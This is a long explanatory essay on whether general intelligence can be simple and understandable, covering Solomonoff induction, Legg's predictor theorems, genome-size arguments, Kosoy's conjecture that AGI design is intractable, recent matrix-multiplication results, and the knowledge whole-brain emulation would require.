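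However, no computer can carry out this method. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and to know which ones to stop waiting for, the method would have to solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. The method is still a useful ideal. A contributor to an online discussion, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, notes that if a human's predictions are computable, the human cannot beat the method's total score by more than a constant, even in a universe that no computer could simulate.

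### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), asked whether a predictor that computers could run might be equally simple and general. Here the predictor has unlimited time and data, and succeeds on a sequence of 0s and 1s if it eventually stops making mistakes. The answer depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

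For any predictor that a computer can run, there is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that it gets wrong at every step. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous symbols. If the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a small child could continue.

The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each prediction. If the extra instructions have length c, a predictor of complexity 5,000 fails on some sequence of complexity at most 5,000 + c. So a predictor that can learn to predict every sequence up to complexity n must itself have complexity of at least about n − c. Otherwise, the sequence built to defeat it would be among those it can learn to predict. Adding randomness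 doesn't help, because the predictor will do no better than chance on a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which it gives the lower probability.

Legg also showed that a predictor with complexity only slightly more than n is enough. It runs all programs up to n bits long in parallel and copies one that matches the data so far. It determines how long to wait from the number of these programs that print forever, which takes about n bits to write down.

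Gödel's work also implies that, once n is large enough, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor masters all sequences up to complexity n. Suppose a program searches every possible proof in the system until it finds one that some predictor does this, then prints that predictor and stops. The program is short, because it needs only a description of the formal system and the number n, and the number one million takes just twenty bits to write. But the shortest description of such a predictor is about n bits long, so for large n the short program cannot print it. The search therefore never succeeds, which means no such proof exists. Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of text.

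Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will lead to rewards.

### From predicting sequences to AGI

An AGI does not have to learn to predict every sequence up to some complexity, because people don't. If a computer could reproduce Ada's guesses, the same trick would produce a sequence that she always predicts wrongly and that is only slightly more complex than her mind. The theorem shows that neither she nor any AGI can be a universal predictor, but it does not establish how complex either must be to write contracts or do physics.

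The sequences that require complex predictors are also very strange. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn to predict every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. Any sequence it can't learn must therefore contain symbols that take at least 2ⁿ steps, however far along it you look. At the 300th symbol, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. As far as anyone knows, weather, speech and share prices don't require anything like this much computation.

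This simple predictor is extremely slow, however. To guess the symbol after the nth, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. With n = 50, that comes to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or 160,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. So simple general predictors exist, and some can run, but not fast enough to be useful. Salamon and colleagues mention a similar case, an algorithm by Marcus Hutter that solves any problem in a broad class nearly as fast as the best provable method, apart from an impractically large fixed delay. Whether a predictor can be simple, general and fast enough for the real world depends on what that world is like, and Legg's theorem doesn't settle it.

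Moreover, complexity in this sense measures length, not how hard something is to understand. A million random digits are extremely complex, but there is nothing about them to understand. The theorem also covers only the predictor's complexity before it receives any data, so a short learning program could become very complex by learning from a library of books.

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. Any program that solves such a problem can be replaced by one that is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. Salamon and colleagues infer from this that computation can be sped up only so far, so the quickest way to predict the outcome of some physical processes may be to let them run. If that is right, there are systems whose outcomes no finite intelligence can predict in advance, but this limit applies equally to human designers and the machines they design.

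The "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready concern learning from limited data. Suppose a learner has to label three unfamiliar mushrooms as safe or poisonous. If all eight possible sets of labels are equally likely, whatever the learner has seen before, then every method gets 1.5 labels right on average, and an expert does no better than chance. So learning can work only in worlds with regularities, and Salamon and colleagues infer that any general intelligence must correspond to a general intelligibility in the tasks it handles. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) instead treats simple sets of labels as more likely. Some learners then do very well on all structured problems, although computers can only approach them in the limit.

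### Four reasons to think intelligence is understandable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would probably kill everyone, think people could in principle understand intelligence. They give four reasons in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the poor record of claims that something is beyond science, such as the old belief that a vital force animates living things, which Lord Kelvin was still defending in 1903. They ask whether anyone would seriously predict that scientists in a million years will know little more about intelligence than people did in 2025. The past failures of such claims are good evidence against concluding that humans can never understand intelligence, though they may seem more common than they were because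 people remember the mysteries that science solved. Scientists could also learn much more about intelligence without ever learning enough to design an AGI, and knowledge that takes a million years to gain wouldn't help people who need it soon.

The essay's argument from regularity is stronger. Fire burns in much the same way everywhere, which hinted that there was something to understand long before chemists understood it. Last week's lottery numbers have no such pattern. Intelligence is more like fire, because roughly the same genes produced brains that chipped handaxes and brains that designed nuclear reactors, and evolution did not add a new region for reactors. Something general must therefore be responsible for both. But it could still consist of hundreds of mechanisms that happen to be useful for many things, and evolution did not need to understand any of them, so the argument supports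 the existence of principles more than their simplicity.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to a gap between what scientists know about single nerve cells and what everyone knows about people, such as that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice. They think there should be a level of explanation in between. Some patients with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke in the same words, so a stable process must be producing it. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so the behaviour has a structure that people can know without simulating every cell. The joke is decent evidence of a mechanism that someone could trace. The mother's predictions are weaker evidence, because her brain is much like her child's. She may be using something closer to a rough copy of the child's mind than to a theory, and she could not write down how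 she does it.

Their main reason is that researchers have already made progress in understanding intelligence. People once had only a vague idea of why simple explanations are better than complicated ones, or of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Both questions now have precise mathematical answers, including Solomonoff's weighting of programs. Engineers also fully understand some superhuman machines, such as Deep Blue, the hand-coded program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. This is direct evidence that parts of intelligence are intelligible, and it is more convincing than an analogy with fire or biology. But nobody yet fully understands a system that is both general and practical. Solomonoff induction is general but impossible to run, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

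Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident about language models. They write that the machinery behind one behaviour might be spread over a thousand places in the network, and that there may be no short, complete description of how such a model works. They compare it to a burning log. Perhaps nobody will ever predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but people did learn what fire is and how to make it.

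## How complicated does a general intelligence have to be?

Even if people could eventually understand a design for AGI, it might be too large to understand before a deadline. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence whose size anyone can estimate, and the genetic instructions for building it are surprisingly short.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each base pair is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 775 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc holds. The genome covers the liver, the skin and the rest of the body as well as the brain, and much of it seems to have no function. If a tenth of it is functional, that part takes up less than 80 megabytes. At 40 characters a line, this is about two million lines of code, and some software companies maintain much longer programs.

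*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) puts the human brain at a hundred billion nerve cells and a hundred trillion connections. Identifying one cell among a hundred billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would fill roughly 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to contain such a list and must instead contain rules for growing a brain that can learn, with experience and chance supplying the rest.

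The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. In 2019 he argued that animals owe much of their ability to inherited wiring, since many can do complicated things soon after birth. Zador and colleagues later imitated the bottleneck by using a small artificial neural network to generate the connection strengths of a larger one. This shrank the description of the larger network by several orders of magnitude, and the larger network could perform nearly as well before any training as a fully trained one. A short description can therefore encode a lot of skill, at least for the tasks they tried.

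The 775-megabyte figure covers only DNA, which does nothing without a cell to read it. One reader of *Computation complexity of AGI design* objected that brains grow from genes together with "their cellular support structures". Most of that machinery is not specific to intelligence, though. A mouse's cells read DNA in much the same way as a person's, so the difference between the two brains must lie mainly in the DNA.

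The objection is stronger against anyone who wants to rewrite the genome as a computer program. In a cell, chemistry folds the proteins, whereas a program would need instructions for simulating the chemistry. These instructions add a fixed length to the Kolmogorov complexity, as translating between any two languages does, and the laws involved are fairly short. But a program that grew a brain molecule by molecule would be hopelessly slow. So the genome is good evidence that a general intelligence has a short description, but much weaker evidence that there is a short program for one that anyone could run. It is even weaker evidence that people could understand the description, since nobody has fully explained Thompson's evolved circuit of 37 logic gates.

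### Evidence from other animals

Salamon and colleagues looked to evolution for signs that intelligence is simple. If intelligence rests on a few general principles, natural selection should be able to produce a more intelligent animal by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding more of the same circuits. They cite studies finding that larger brains correlate with greater cognitive ability among people, among rats, and across species.

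Comparisons across species are hard to interpret because species differ in much more than brain size, and a larger brain might have room for more special-purpose circuits. Brain size also doesn't reliably predict intelligence, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. Comparisons within a species are more convincing because two rats, for example, share nearly all their specialised wiring. If the rat with the bigger brain learns better, having more of the same tissue probably helps.

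The separate evolution of complex learning in octopuses, crows, elephants and primates is also limited as evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which resembled a flatworm, already had a nervous system. Salamon and colleagues conclude that complex learning is relatively easy to evolve from that starting point. They also mention Robin Hanson's suggestion that the first nervous systems may have required a coincidence so unlikely that it never happens on most worlds with life.

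Human weaknesses suggest a different answer. People recognise faces effortlessly but struggle to multiply long numbers in their heads, and they often handle abstract ideas by picturing them. Salamon and colleagues took this as a sign that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking skill, and that a mind can get close to general intelligence by reusing specific abilities for new purposes. They found a similar mixture of general and specific advances in human culture, where communities became more capable through the scientific method and market economics, but also through potato farming and plastics. AI research up to 2010 had advanced partly through general tools for reasoning about uncertain evidence, and partly through tricks such as the method Google used to rank web pages.

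### A Swiss army knife or one learning system

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of specialized tools for the problems our ancestors faced. They argued that natural selection has no particular tendency to build simple, general principles into living things, so anyone studying a mind should expect many different parts.

In 2002 Yudkowsky agreed with much of this and called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He compared the brain's internal systems to the heart, which doesn't catch prey but keeps the body working. He thought AI had failed so often because its researchers had "physics envy" and kept looking for a single idea that would explain everything. He advised designers to assume that the problem was always harder and deeper than it looked. People can understand a complex set of principles, so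 this is consistent with his later view that they could in principle understand intelligence. But it suggests that understanding it would take a long time.

The opposite view is that the brain is mostly one general learning system that specialises through what it learns. When researchers redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that region developed responses to visual features. Some blind people who find their way by echoes process those echoes in brain regions that normally handle vision. Such changes would be hard to explain if each region came with elaborate wiring for one job.

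Defenders of specialised parts reply that rewired regions work less well than the usual ones, and that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody. Damage to one region can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. Those who favour a general learner can explain some of this by location, since the region nearest the input from the eyes would end up handling vision. But location does not explain why some functions never return after an injury. The evidence probably fits a general learner with a good deal of inherited structure better than either extreme.

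In 2002 Yudkowsky described neural networks as applicable to many problems but not generally intelligent, and expected that designers would have to provide many interdependent subsystems. Developers have instead used broadly similar training methods for text, images and sound, and let the networks develop their own internal parts. Yudkowsky may still be right that a finished mind needs many specialised parts, but it doesn't follow that people have to design them.

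### What a builder can leave out

Engineers who copy ideas from the brain can ignore much of its wiring. For example, a line of code can match the rhythm of certain crustacean nerve cells. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes argues that engineers can simplify any useful brain circuit this way, because the useful part of what it does cannot be very complicated, even if the circuit may work in a bizarre way.

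Motion detection is a good example. Biologists have argued for more than half a century about which of two models describes the cells that let a frog spot a moving bug. One comes from work on a weevil and the other from work on a rabbit. In 2017 researchers published a wiring diagram of the cells that detect motion in a fruit fly, including which connections excite and which inhibit, but it did not settle the argument. Engineers have nevertheless built many devices that detect motion, including the cheap sensors that switch on porch lights.

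Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it is a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards. Any trick it uses must improve its predictions, searches or decisions, so there should be an explanation in those terms. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places evolved instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499. It would have spread because it helped slightly more often, and there might be no simple account of what it computes.

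Byrnes therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be far easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 nerve cells. A researcher studying human intelligence knows what to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. In the worm, it is hard to tell whether a feature is an accident or helps the animal survive something that happens once every five generations. Understanding everything a nervous system does for survival could take centuries, but someone building AGI only needs to understand the part that produces certain abilities.

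Separating useful functions from biological detail is harder in practice. Yudkowsky warned in 2002 that designers who simplify the brain should worry about leaving out something important. Studies of brain damage suggested that a region apparently used for recognising faces also helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of any kind. A designer who left it out of an early AI as an unnecessary human quirk might lose a general ability without noticing.

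Byrnes also thinks that people could build AGI without understanding the brain's complicated social instincts, although understanding them would help a lot in making it safe. So the simplest design that counts as AGI may lack the instincts that make people care about each other. He describes his optimism about the neocortex as a gut feeling, and acknowledges that he is disagreeing with many neuroscientists who know far more than he does.

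### If evolution was lucky

A short design can still be extremely hard to find. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, which Vanessa Kosoy published under the name Squark, conjectures that creating AGI from scratch is intractable. On this view, natural selection found the hard part of the brain by a fluke, so the human genome is a poor guide to what designers can achieve.

A search may need a fluke to succeed when partial progress brings no benefit. Suppose a machine has 20 switches that must all be set correctly. If nothing happens until all 20 are right, a blind search may have to try up to 1,048,576 combinations. But if the machine improves a little with each correct switch, someone can set the switches one at a time in at most 20 attempts. Natural selection works well when each small change helps, as in the second case. Kosoy supposes that the hard part of intelligence was more like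 the first case.

The essay measures difficulty with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity due to Leonid Levin. For each program that produces an object, it adds the program's length to the logarithm of its running time, and the smallest total is the object's complexity. One reader objected that running time hardly counts in this measure, because even 2¹⁰⁰ steps add only 100 to the total, and thought plain running time would better capture how hard a search is. Kosoy replied that the measure applied to programs that produce the AGI's code, and that an AGI that spent ages searching for its own design after it was switched on would score badly for intelligence, because the intelligence score accounts for limited resources.

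Kosoy's reasons for expecting a high total come from NP-complete problems. Proposed answers to these problems are quick to check, but nobody has a fast method that always finds a correct one. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them, and Kosoy suspects that such a "magic wand" is mathematically impossible. AGI looks like another magic wand to Kosoy, because people could give it any problem. Kosoy's other reason involves Solomonoff induction. A computer can carry out a version limited to programs that run for at most T steps, but the work grows roughly as T × 2ᵀ, which is already more than 10³² steps when T is 100. A fast solver for NP-complete problems would make the task manageable.

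One objection readers raised to this analogy is that NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, while a mind mostly deals with ordinary ones. Nobody has a fast method that always finds the shortest route through several hundred cities, but delivery companies routinely find good routes. Kosoy replied that some problems are hard even to solve approximately, or on average. That is true, but it does not show that designing AGI is one of them. Another reader pointed out that a short program can generate an encrypted sequence that no efficient predictor could continue, so a measure of intelligence that expects an AI to predict every simple sequence demands too much. Kosoy compared this to an exam with some impossible questions, which nobody answers and which therefore don't affect the ranking of the candidates. But this also means that an AI can do well without solving the impossible questions.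 *10 quick takes about AGI* expresses a broader suspicion that results from complexity theory are mostly irrelevant as limits on what people or AI can do.

The theory of NP-complete problems also changed in October 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, grows exponentially with n in the worst case. The new algorithms take longer than any fixed power of n but less than exponential time. P versus NP, the question of whether any algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time bounded by a fixed power of n, remains open.

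Kosoy's essay never mentioned the hypothesis, but it conjectured that the difficulty of finding an AGI grows exponentially with the length of the program. The analogy with NP-complete problems now gives less reason to expect that. The search could still be impractical, though. For instance, if finding a program of n bits took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, the difficulty would grow more slowly than exponentially, but for an 80-megabyte program the number of steps would still have more than six million digits.

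Kosoy checked the idea of a lucky evolutionary step against the timing of events. If a step would normally take far longer than the time available, then on a planet where it did happen, it is about equally likely to have happened at any point in the window. Kosoy worried that something that made intelligence useful might have evolved shortly before the lucky step, which would be a suspicious coincidence. The best candidate was hands, which Kosoy dated to about 100 million years ago. Trees have perhaps 600 million years left on Earth, so the window is about 700 million years long. A lucky step would fall in the first 100 million of those years about one time in seven, which is too often to count strongly against the theory.

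Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the argument that engineers should be able to build intelligence because blind evolution managed it. The flaw in this argument is the selection effect that Kosoy's essay relies on. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question, so our own existence may be little evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom found that the argument still has some force, but how much depends on how people should reason about their own existence. On one view, we should favour theories that predict more observers like us, which favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily. On another view, we shouldn't favour theories for that reason, but evidence from other animals still helps. Clever octopuses and crows are not our ancestors, so we would exist whether or not they had evolved. If complex learning were a fluke,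 it would be surprising for it to have evolved several times on one planet. After reading the paper, Kosoy admitted that the essay's treatment of these issues was naive, but still thought that superintelligence was more likely to come from human brains than from a new design.

The evidence from other animals does not rule out a lucky step before the first nervous systems, or one between clever animals such as octopuses and people, who alone can do things like write contracts. Kosoy was unsure where the lucky step came, but thought the AI software of the time had not reached it, and gave proving theorems and formulating theories of physics as examples of what narrow AI could not do. AI has since become very good at mathematics. In November 2026 a model at OpenAI settled a question about matrices that mathematicians had worked on for 57 years.

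Someone who still believes in the lucky step could reply that the models learned from human writing. In the comments, Kosoy suggested that the brain's rules of thumb might be impossible to invent without copying them from an actual brain. Human brains produced the writing, so a network that learns to imitate it may pick up some of the same rules. If so, a weaker form of the conjecture could still be true, but it would not prevent people from building AGI, since they could copy the hard part from text without scanning a brain.

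### Whether better algorithms are more complicated

Richard Ngo wrote an essay doubting that intelligence has a clean mathematical theory. In a dispute that followed in 2018, participants used matrix multiplication to argue about whether people could understand an efficient general intelligence. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications and can be written in a few lines of code.

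In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split into quarters, those quarters into smaller quarters, and so on, with the trick applied at every level. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the textbook method uses about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's about 282 million. For matrices with n rows, his method takes about n²·⁸¹ steps. Later improvements were more complicated. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes how researchers combined a technique of Strassen's, the laser method, with another algorithm that specifies how to handle the blocks of a large matrix. By 2024 the exponent was down to about 2.371.

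One participant in the dispute took this as a warning that intelligence might follow the same pattern. Each faster algorithm had been more complicated than the last, so perhaps no algorithm as strong as the human mind is simple enough for anyone to prove much about it. Kosoy saw two likely possibilities. There might be a best exponent, reached by a method that mathematicians could find, understand and prove optimal. Or there might be an endless series of better algorithms, each more complicated and harder to find, in which case mathematicians could probably prove that instead. Either way, there would be a theory that people could understand. But Kosoy added that if intelligence resembles the second case, AGI could take much longer, because evolution's search used enormous resources that people cannot easily match.

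The best exponent for matrix multiplication turned out to be 9/4. Most researchers had expected 2, the lowest possible, since the product of two n-by-n matrices itself contains n² numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions on this came down to a sense of how the world should be. In October 2026 OpenAI published algorithms that come arbitrarily close to 9/4, and in November it published a proof that no algorithm can go below it. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is about three million for matrices with 1,024 rows.

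Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains that the proof starts with a network that finds repeats in a list by sorting it and comparing neighbouring entries. If matrices could be multiplied faster than the claimed limit, many such networks could be compressed into one, which would be smaller than finding repeats requires.

One of Kosoy's two possibilities was a best exponent, with a method and a proof simple enough for human mathematicians to find and understand. An AI model found the best exponent and a proof of it, so nobody knows whether people would have done so unaided. It is also unclear how well people understand the proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University found the paper long and hard to follow. Zamir and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts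 Institute of Technology noticed that it also contained a major result about how many logic gates a circuit needs to find repeats, a type of problem on which researchers had made little progress since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it.

The pattern of growing complexity may have ended with the October algorithms. Gigazine's *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026) reproduces a post, apparently from OpenAI's team, that calls the October result "particularly clean". This may refer only to the tidy fraction. But if the method is also simpler than its predecessors, then methods grew more complicated between 1969 and 2024 because of the route researchers took, not because the problem required it. Algorithms that get closer to 9/4 need not be more complicated either, provided that one recipe covers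 every case and the user only has to choose how close to get.

The more complicated methods of multiplying matrices have little effect on how companies train AI. As Kosoy pointed out in 2018, the textbook method is good enough for most purposes, and the chips that train language models still rely mainly on it. A few lines of code and enough hardware are sufficient to multiply matrices, even though the best possible method is much harder to understand. The first AGI also only has to be good enough, so its design could be much simpler than the most efficient one. How much simpler depends on how much inefficiency the available hardware can make up for.

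## Does whole-brain emulation need less understanding than designing AGI?

The deadline argument assumes that people could emulate a brain while knowing less about intelligence than they would need to design AGI. The economist Robin Hanson has defended this idea since the 1990s by comparing a brain to old software. Suppose a company relies on a payroll program written in 1985 for a computer that nobody makes any more, and the programmers have retired. The company could hire someone to study the program and rewrite it, or to write an emulator, a program that makes a new computer carry out each of the old computer's basic instructions. The emulator's author has to know exactly what those instructions do, but doesn't need to know anything about payroll.

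On this view, brain cells are like the old computer and a person's mind is like the payroll program. Researchers would have to learn how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and record which cells a particular brain has and how they connect. They would not have to work out how the brain plans a holiday or gets a joke.

A popular objection is that people built aeroplanes without first scanning a bird, so engineers will probably design machine intelligence before anyone copies a brain. Defenders of emulation answer that a machine can be easy to build and still come late, because somebody has to think of it first. For example, Stonehenge is probably older than the abacus, though an abacus is much easier to build.

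Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the claim in more detail in 2008, after a workshop in Oxford that Hanson attended. They thought a team would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the rules for how each small part changes from moment to moment. The team could record how a piece of brain is organised without knowing why it is organised that way. For example, if thinking depends on large groups of cells firing in rhythm, an accurate model of the cells will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows that it matters. But they said the team would need some understanding of what the brain does, both to know which data to collect and to test the result, a subject that takes up one page of their report of well over a hundred.

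### What people must know at each step

A team would have to scan a brain, turn the images into a wiring diagram, give each cell and connection its properties, run the model, and check that it works.

To scan a brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They can do this without knowing how thinking works, but they need to know in advance which features matter, because slicing destroys the brain. Electron microscopes show shapes very well but reveal little about chemistry, such as which signalling chemical a cell releases. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a newer method that uses a swelling gel to expand the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size. Ordinary light microscopes can then pick out the connections, and coloured labels can mark particular proteins.

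Software then traces each cell from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. People correct its mistakes. This step needs the least understanding, because a tracer has to know what a nerve cell looks like but not what it does. It is also where AI has helped most. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per cell, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per cell. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, one copy would need about 20 months to check a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of a mouse's brain, but a company can run many copies.

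Assigning properties to the cells is much harder. The wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but little about how strongly one cell affects another or how quickly a cell recovers after firing. In a small animal, researchers can record the living cells first and then adjust the model until it produces similar activity. This doesn't work for a mammal, because nobody can record enough of its cells. The best optical recordings follow about a million cells some 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times as many. Researchers would therefore have to infer how a human cell behaves from its shape and chemistry, using rules worked out in smaller animals. Nobody knows how to do this reliably yet.

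The team would also have to know how connections change with experience, since a machine that cannot learn is not an AGI. Most existing models keep every connection at a fixed strength. Learning is hard to study at this scale because the highest-resolution microscopes destroy the tissue, so nobody can photograph all of a brain's synapses, teach the animal something, and photograph them again. Learning also seems to be sensitive to small chemical changes. Some sedatives stop people from forming new memories, and a night without sleep weakens memories from the day before. By contrast, people can often still think and talk after losing a good deal of brain tissue to injury. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore hold a sensible conversation on its first day but gradually become less like the person it was copied from.

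### Using computing power in place of understanding

How much a team has to know also depends on how much detail the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a human emulation would need at several levels of detail, and when a million dollars would buy that much. They gave a range of years because prices could follow the trend for supercomputers or the one for ordinary computers.

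| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year when $1 million buys it (2008 forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| When each cell fires, and its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of each small part of every cell | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part as well | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Emulating a brain molecule by molecule would require hardly any brain science, because the molecules would follow ordinary physics. Modelling only the firing of whole cells takes 10²⁵ times less computing power, but requires knowing how to summarise everything inside a cell in a few numbers. Computing power can therefore replace understanding, but the amount needed rises very steeply as understanding decreases.

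Emulation is practical only if the brain has a level of detail below which nothing important happens. Computers have such a level, since a programmer can ignore the exact currents in a chip and consider only whether each part holds a 0 or a 1. Turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies can affect large ones, and a forecast that leaves out the small ones fails. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain is more like the computer, and said that emulation would not be feasible if they were wrong. Most participants in their workshop guessed that the right level was somewhere in the first three rows of the table, but the computing power needed still varies by a factor of ten million across those rows.

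Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain at the simplest level of detail. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion cells, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. Five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. But the simulation was far from a copy of a brain, because they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each cell only 600 connections on average, which Schons puts at five to ten times too few.

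### Whether anyone could tell that a copy works

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who coined the term "whole-brain emulation", used to stress that a team could scan a brain and put its mechanisms together without knowing everything about it. In a podcast interview, he said he had come to find this a bit naive, because it assumes that the team has collected the right data, converted them correctly into the numbers the model uses, and chosen the right model. Each of these assumptions needs testing. To test a model of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the team has to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works. It makes sense to ask whether the model is a particular person's hippocampus only after that test. So a team would need to understand a great deal about human brains in general, but not what makes that person's brain different from anyone else's.

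Steven Byrnes discussed Koene's argument in 2021 and compared emulation to running a program file. Anyone can run a program that factors very large numbers, even though working out its method from the file alone might take an expert months. This is easy because engineers know exactly what a processor does with each instruction, but nobody has such a complete account of what brain cells do. Byrnes expects that some of what the cells do is so subtle that researchers would never think to measure it unless they already knew what the brain was trying to achieve.

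Suppose a mistake in the manual for the 1985 computer makes the emulator round every fraction down, when the old machine rounded to the nearest penny. If the author still has an old machine, she can run the payroll program on both and look for the first step where they disagree. If no old machine is left, she can only check the payslips, and she has to know something about payroll to see that they are wrong. Emulating a brain is like the second case, because the scan destroys the original.

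Someone testing a payroll program doesn't need to know as much about payroll as someone writing it. In the same way, a man's wife could probably tell within an hour whether an emulation of him was a good one, even if she had never heard of the hippocampus. But she couldn't say which of a hundred thousand assumptions about cells was wrong. A team that can test only the whole brain is like someone setting 20 switches on a machine that does nothing until all of them are right. Testing each region separately makes the search far easier, but the team then has to know what each region should do.

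A team could partly avoid this problem by comparing the model's activity with recordings from living brains, region by region, without knowing what the activity is for. But activity differs between brains, and within the same brain from one occasion to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected nerve cells can behave chaotically, so a perfect emulation would soon drift from the original. The team therefore has to know which differences are harmless, which requires some idea of what the activity does. Koene seems right that a team needs some understanding of function, but he hasn't shown that it needs enough to design an AGI.

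A dispute in March 2026 over whether a startup had uploaded a fruit fly illustrates the problem. Two years earlier, a group at Berkeley had used the wiring diagram of a fly's brain to predict which cells respond to sugar and control feeding. The startup, Eon Systems, connected this model to a simulated body, and its video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and eats attracted millions of views. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly, but its own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the project a work in progress.

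The Carboncopies Foundation, which Koene co-founded, studies how to test emulations. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switched on and off. A random signal, or a model of another animal's brain, could have produced something that looked much like a fly. The foundation wants researchers to check instead whether the model's cells fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and whether the model has the internal compass that flies use to keep track of direction. Researchers can make the second check only because they already know that flies have a compass. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation had advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, who also advises Eon, shared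 his comment.

Byrnes agrees with Koene that people will probably understand the brain's methods well enough to build AGI before they can emulate a brain. His main reason is that he thinks emulation is much harder, because it has to reproduce most of the brain's complexity, which an AGI designer can leave out. He also thinks that, in practice, people can only make up for gaps in their knowledge of brain cells by understanding what the cells compute. That last claim is probably too strong. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest measuring everything possible in a few small animals, then finding out by experiment which biological details a model can do without. This would take a lot of work but wouldn't require a theory of intelligence.

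### Training a network on brain recordings

One reader of Byrnes's post proposed a way to avoid nearly all of this. Researchers would record a great deal of a person's brain activity and behaviour, train a neural network to predict what comes next, and then let the network run on its own predictions. The reader thought this might work before other kinds of AGI, because it is often easier to train a network to imitate a finished system than to train one from scratch.

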